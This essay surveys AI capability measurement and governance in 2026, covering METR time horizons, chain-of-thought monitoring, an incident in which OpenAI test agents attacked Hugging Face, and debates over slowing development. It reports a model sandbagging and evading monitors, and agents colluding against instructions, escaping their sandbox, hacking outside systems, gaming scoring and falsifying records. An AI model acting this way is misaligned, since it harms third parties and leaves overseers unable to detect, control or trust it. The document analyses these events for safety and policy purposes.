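This works well only if the collection includes enough tasks about as long as the horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and *k* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would finish about 21 of them, and one with a 32-hour horizon would finish about 25. A difference of four tasks, which could easily be due to luck, would double the estimate. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

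The human completion times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in them might reduce the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but it couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60 per cent.

In November, METR published a new version of its chart, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. It had taken about six months to replace the earlier version, which could no longer measure the most capable models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving rapidly at work that a computer can check but did worse when they had to use judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and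 colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Tests can also make models look too capable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, which is much messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this view some support. In October, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at an estimated 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was twice the share in March but far below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest. Both figures could be right, because they describe different kinds of work, but a regulator asking how capable AI is would still get answers that differ several-fold.

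Outsiders also depend on what companies let them see. Anthropic said it had cut evidence from METR's study of its research to avoid speeding up competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure what it meant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's understanding of what might slow further progress changed several times during the study.

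### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers call this text a chain of thought, and they use other AI systems to search it for signs of cheating or sabotage. This monitoring is one of the few ways to notice a bad plan before a model carries it out, but it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that drives its behaviour.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has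 tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably does what its developers intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

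People who rely on monitoring worry when it gets worse at catching misbehaviour, because a drop in flags is then less reassuring. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 90 cases. A newer model with 45 flags looks twice as safe, but if the monitors now catch only half the cases, it has misbehaved 90 times. OpenAI's monitors probably didn't get that much worse on ordinary tasks, since Astra had no instructions to evade them there.

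Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing internally before writing anything. Several safety researchers were more concerned about later models, fearing that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

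### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

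OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this, but the security leaders who later needed to know did not grasp its significance |
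| 27 June | Used a shared message board to move through the network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal system | Rebuilt the system and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network | Began stopping the tests and connected the agents to the attack |
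| 21 July | | Disclosed its involvement |

About eight weeks passed between the first sightings and the decision to stop. By then, the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes that the test's designers hadn't noticed. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI hadn't included in its version, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

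OpenAI already knew that AI systems cheat. Its report describes a game-playing program from a decade earlier that kept collecting the same rewards instead of finishing a boat race. But OpenAI hadn't expected agents trained to work in teams to find ways to cooperate when they were supposed to work alone. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and OpenAI accidentally gave some of them higher scores for doing so.

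The incident was a failure of control as well as knowledge, because OpenAI already had much of what it needed to prevent the attack. It had tools for monitoring chains of thought but wasn't using them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. In a later test, adding the software and instructions that normally surround ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which a model broke into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

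The incident was difficult to investigate. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained records that the agents under investigation had falsified, though always on a small scale. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of such incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company may already be testing the model's successor by then.

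Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing. None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe. OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, fears it may be the last one we get. More hopefully, these incidents may be the kind of small, correctable accidents that Collingridge wanted societies to learn from. But the lessons will help only if later accidents are similar, and OpenAI warns that they may not be.

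### What governments can do

Governments can't respond to an incident they don't know about. In June 2026, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No one noticed until August, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, about three months after the incident.

The European Union has the broadest AI law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the law's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But in July the EU postponed the requirements for systems it considers high-risk. The requirements for uses such as hiring and lending moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved to August 2028. The delay leaves a governance gap for those uses but has little effect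 on the risk of agents escaping from a test.

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a court can't enforce it, but older laws still apply. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August, about five weeks after the company disclosed its part in the attack. Bhidé expects existing institutions to adapt in this way. A subpoena can establish what happened and perhaps lead to penalties, but it comes after the harm.

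Whether all this is a governance gap depends partly on which rules one thinks AI needs, and Ogburn's examples had the same problem. But the companies themselves are asking for rules that don't exist. OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to report how much AI is speeding up their own research, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much more than that.

### A century in a decade

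So far, AI has put pressure on a few companies and regulators. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it could soon put pressure on nearly every institution. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while by one estimate the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. At first this barely changes total research effort, because AI's contribution is small. Suppose AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do, and the amount it does grows tenfold each year. After two years it would do about as much as people, and after three years roughly ten times as much. Total research effort would then be growing almost as fast as AI's.

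MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought having only a day to decide would have led to a much riskier choice.

If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from what doesn't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of normal technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a slow institution, they cite American regulators, who met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce the meeting at least 15 days in advance. If technology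 advanced ten times as fast, it would advance as much during a 15-day wait as it does now in 150 days. The EU's 16-month postponement would be equivalent to more than 13 years.

This part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is convincing if progress does become that fast. The forecast is much less certain, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments. They accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or particle physics. METR's estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, not a tenfold increase.

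Institutions can also change how quickly they act. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false. A company can adopt such a rule far more easily than a legislature can shorten its debates. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help people make decisions faster, but they expect people to face some of the hardest decisions before the advisers are good enough. They argue that people should prepare for rapid progress now, without claiming that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

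### Have developers slowed down?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It moved staff to security and safety, and wrote that a significant number of training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met stricter security standards. The Associated Press reported a further pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

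These decisions delayed the companies in a competitive market, and they are evidence against the view that nobody will slow down until a catastrophe happens. But most followed an incident or a bad test result, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume.

OpenAI also reports that its documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. This figure measures effort, so it can't show whether control is improving faster than the models' capabilities.

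AI might do some of the safety research itself. In August, Anthropic published a study in which AI systems acting as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, cases where a model behaves in ways its developers don't intend. This is probably the best recent evidence for optimism, because if AI can speed up safety research as much as it speeds up other AI research, the knowledge gap need not widen.

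However, people can mitigate a failure only after identifying it, and OpenAI's worst problem in July was one it had not recognised. METR's November results also suggest that AI is still poor at devising useful tests of other AI systems. Safety research may therefore speed up most where the problem is already clear and success is easy to check.

### Should they slow down more?

In September, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down enough for safety to keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

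Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The most detailed account is UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The delay was at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had caused it. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

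Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough, so he proposes principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before releasing it, and publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous one. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

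Amodei also wants to limit how quickly AI can be used to build its own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later models, except for safety work. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six rounds of development a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's rule. It wouldn't limit how much a model could improve in each round, so a very large improvement in a single round could still take people by surprise.

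On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. Such limits would require a reliable measure of intelligence above the human level, and METR already has trouble measuring existing models.

Some opponents distrust the people who would enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei thinks a lot about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to shape the rules and keep newcomers out. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the September appeals were about safety or business strategy. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, and a law would hold back its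 rivals too. This is a good reason to scrutinise the details, but a company can benefit from a rule that also makes people safer.

Others see no need for a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied as much in September, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

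Competition limits what any company can do alone. Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company paused for a year to solve a hard safety problem, several others might overtake it without solving the problem. An American law would remove this difficulty between American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Without an agreement between the two countries, the lead over China would still limit how long a pause could last.
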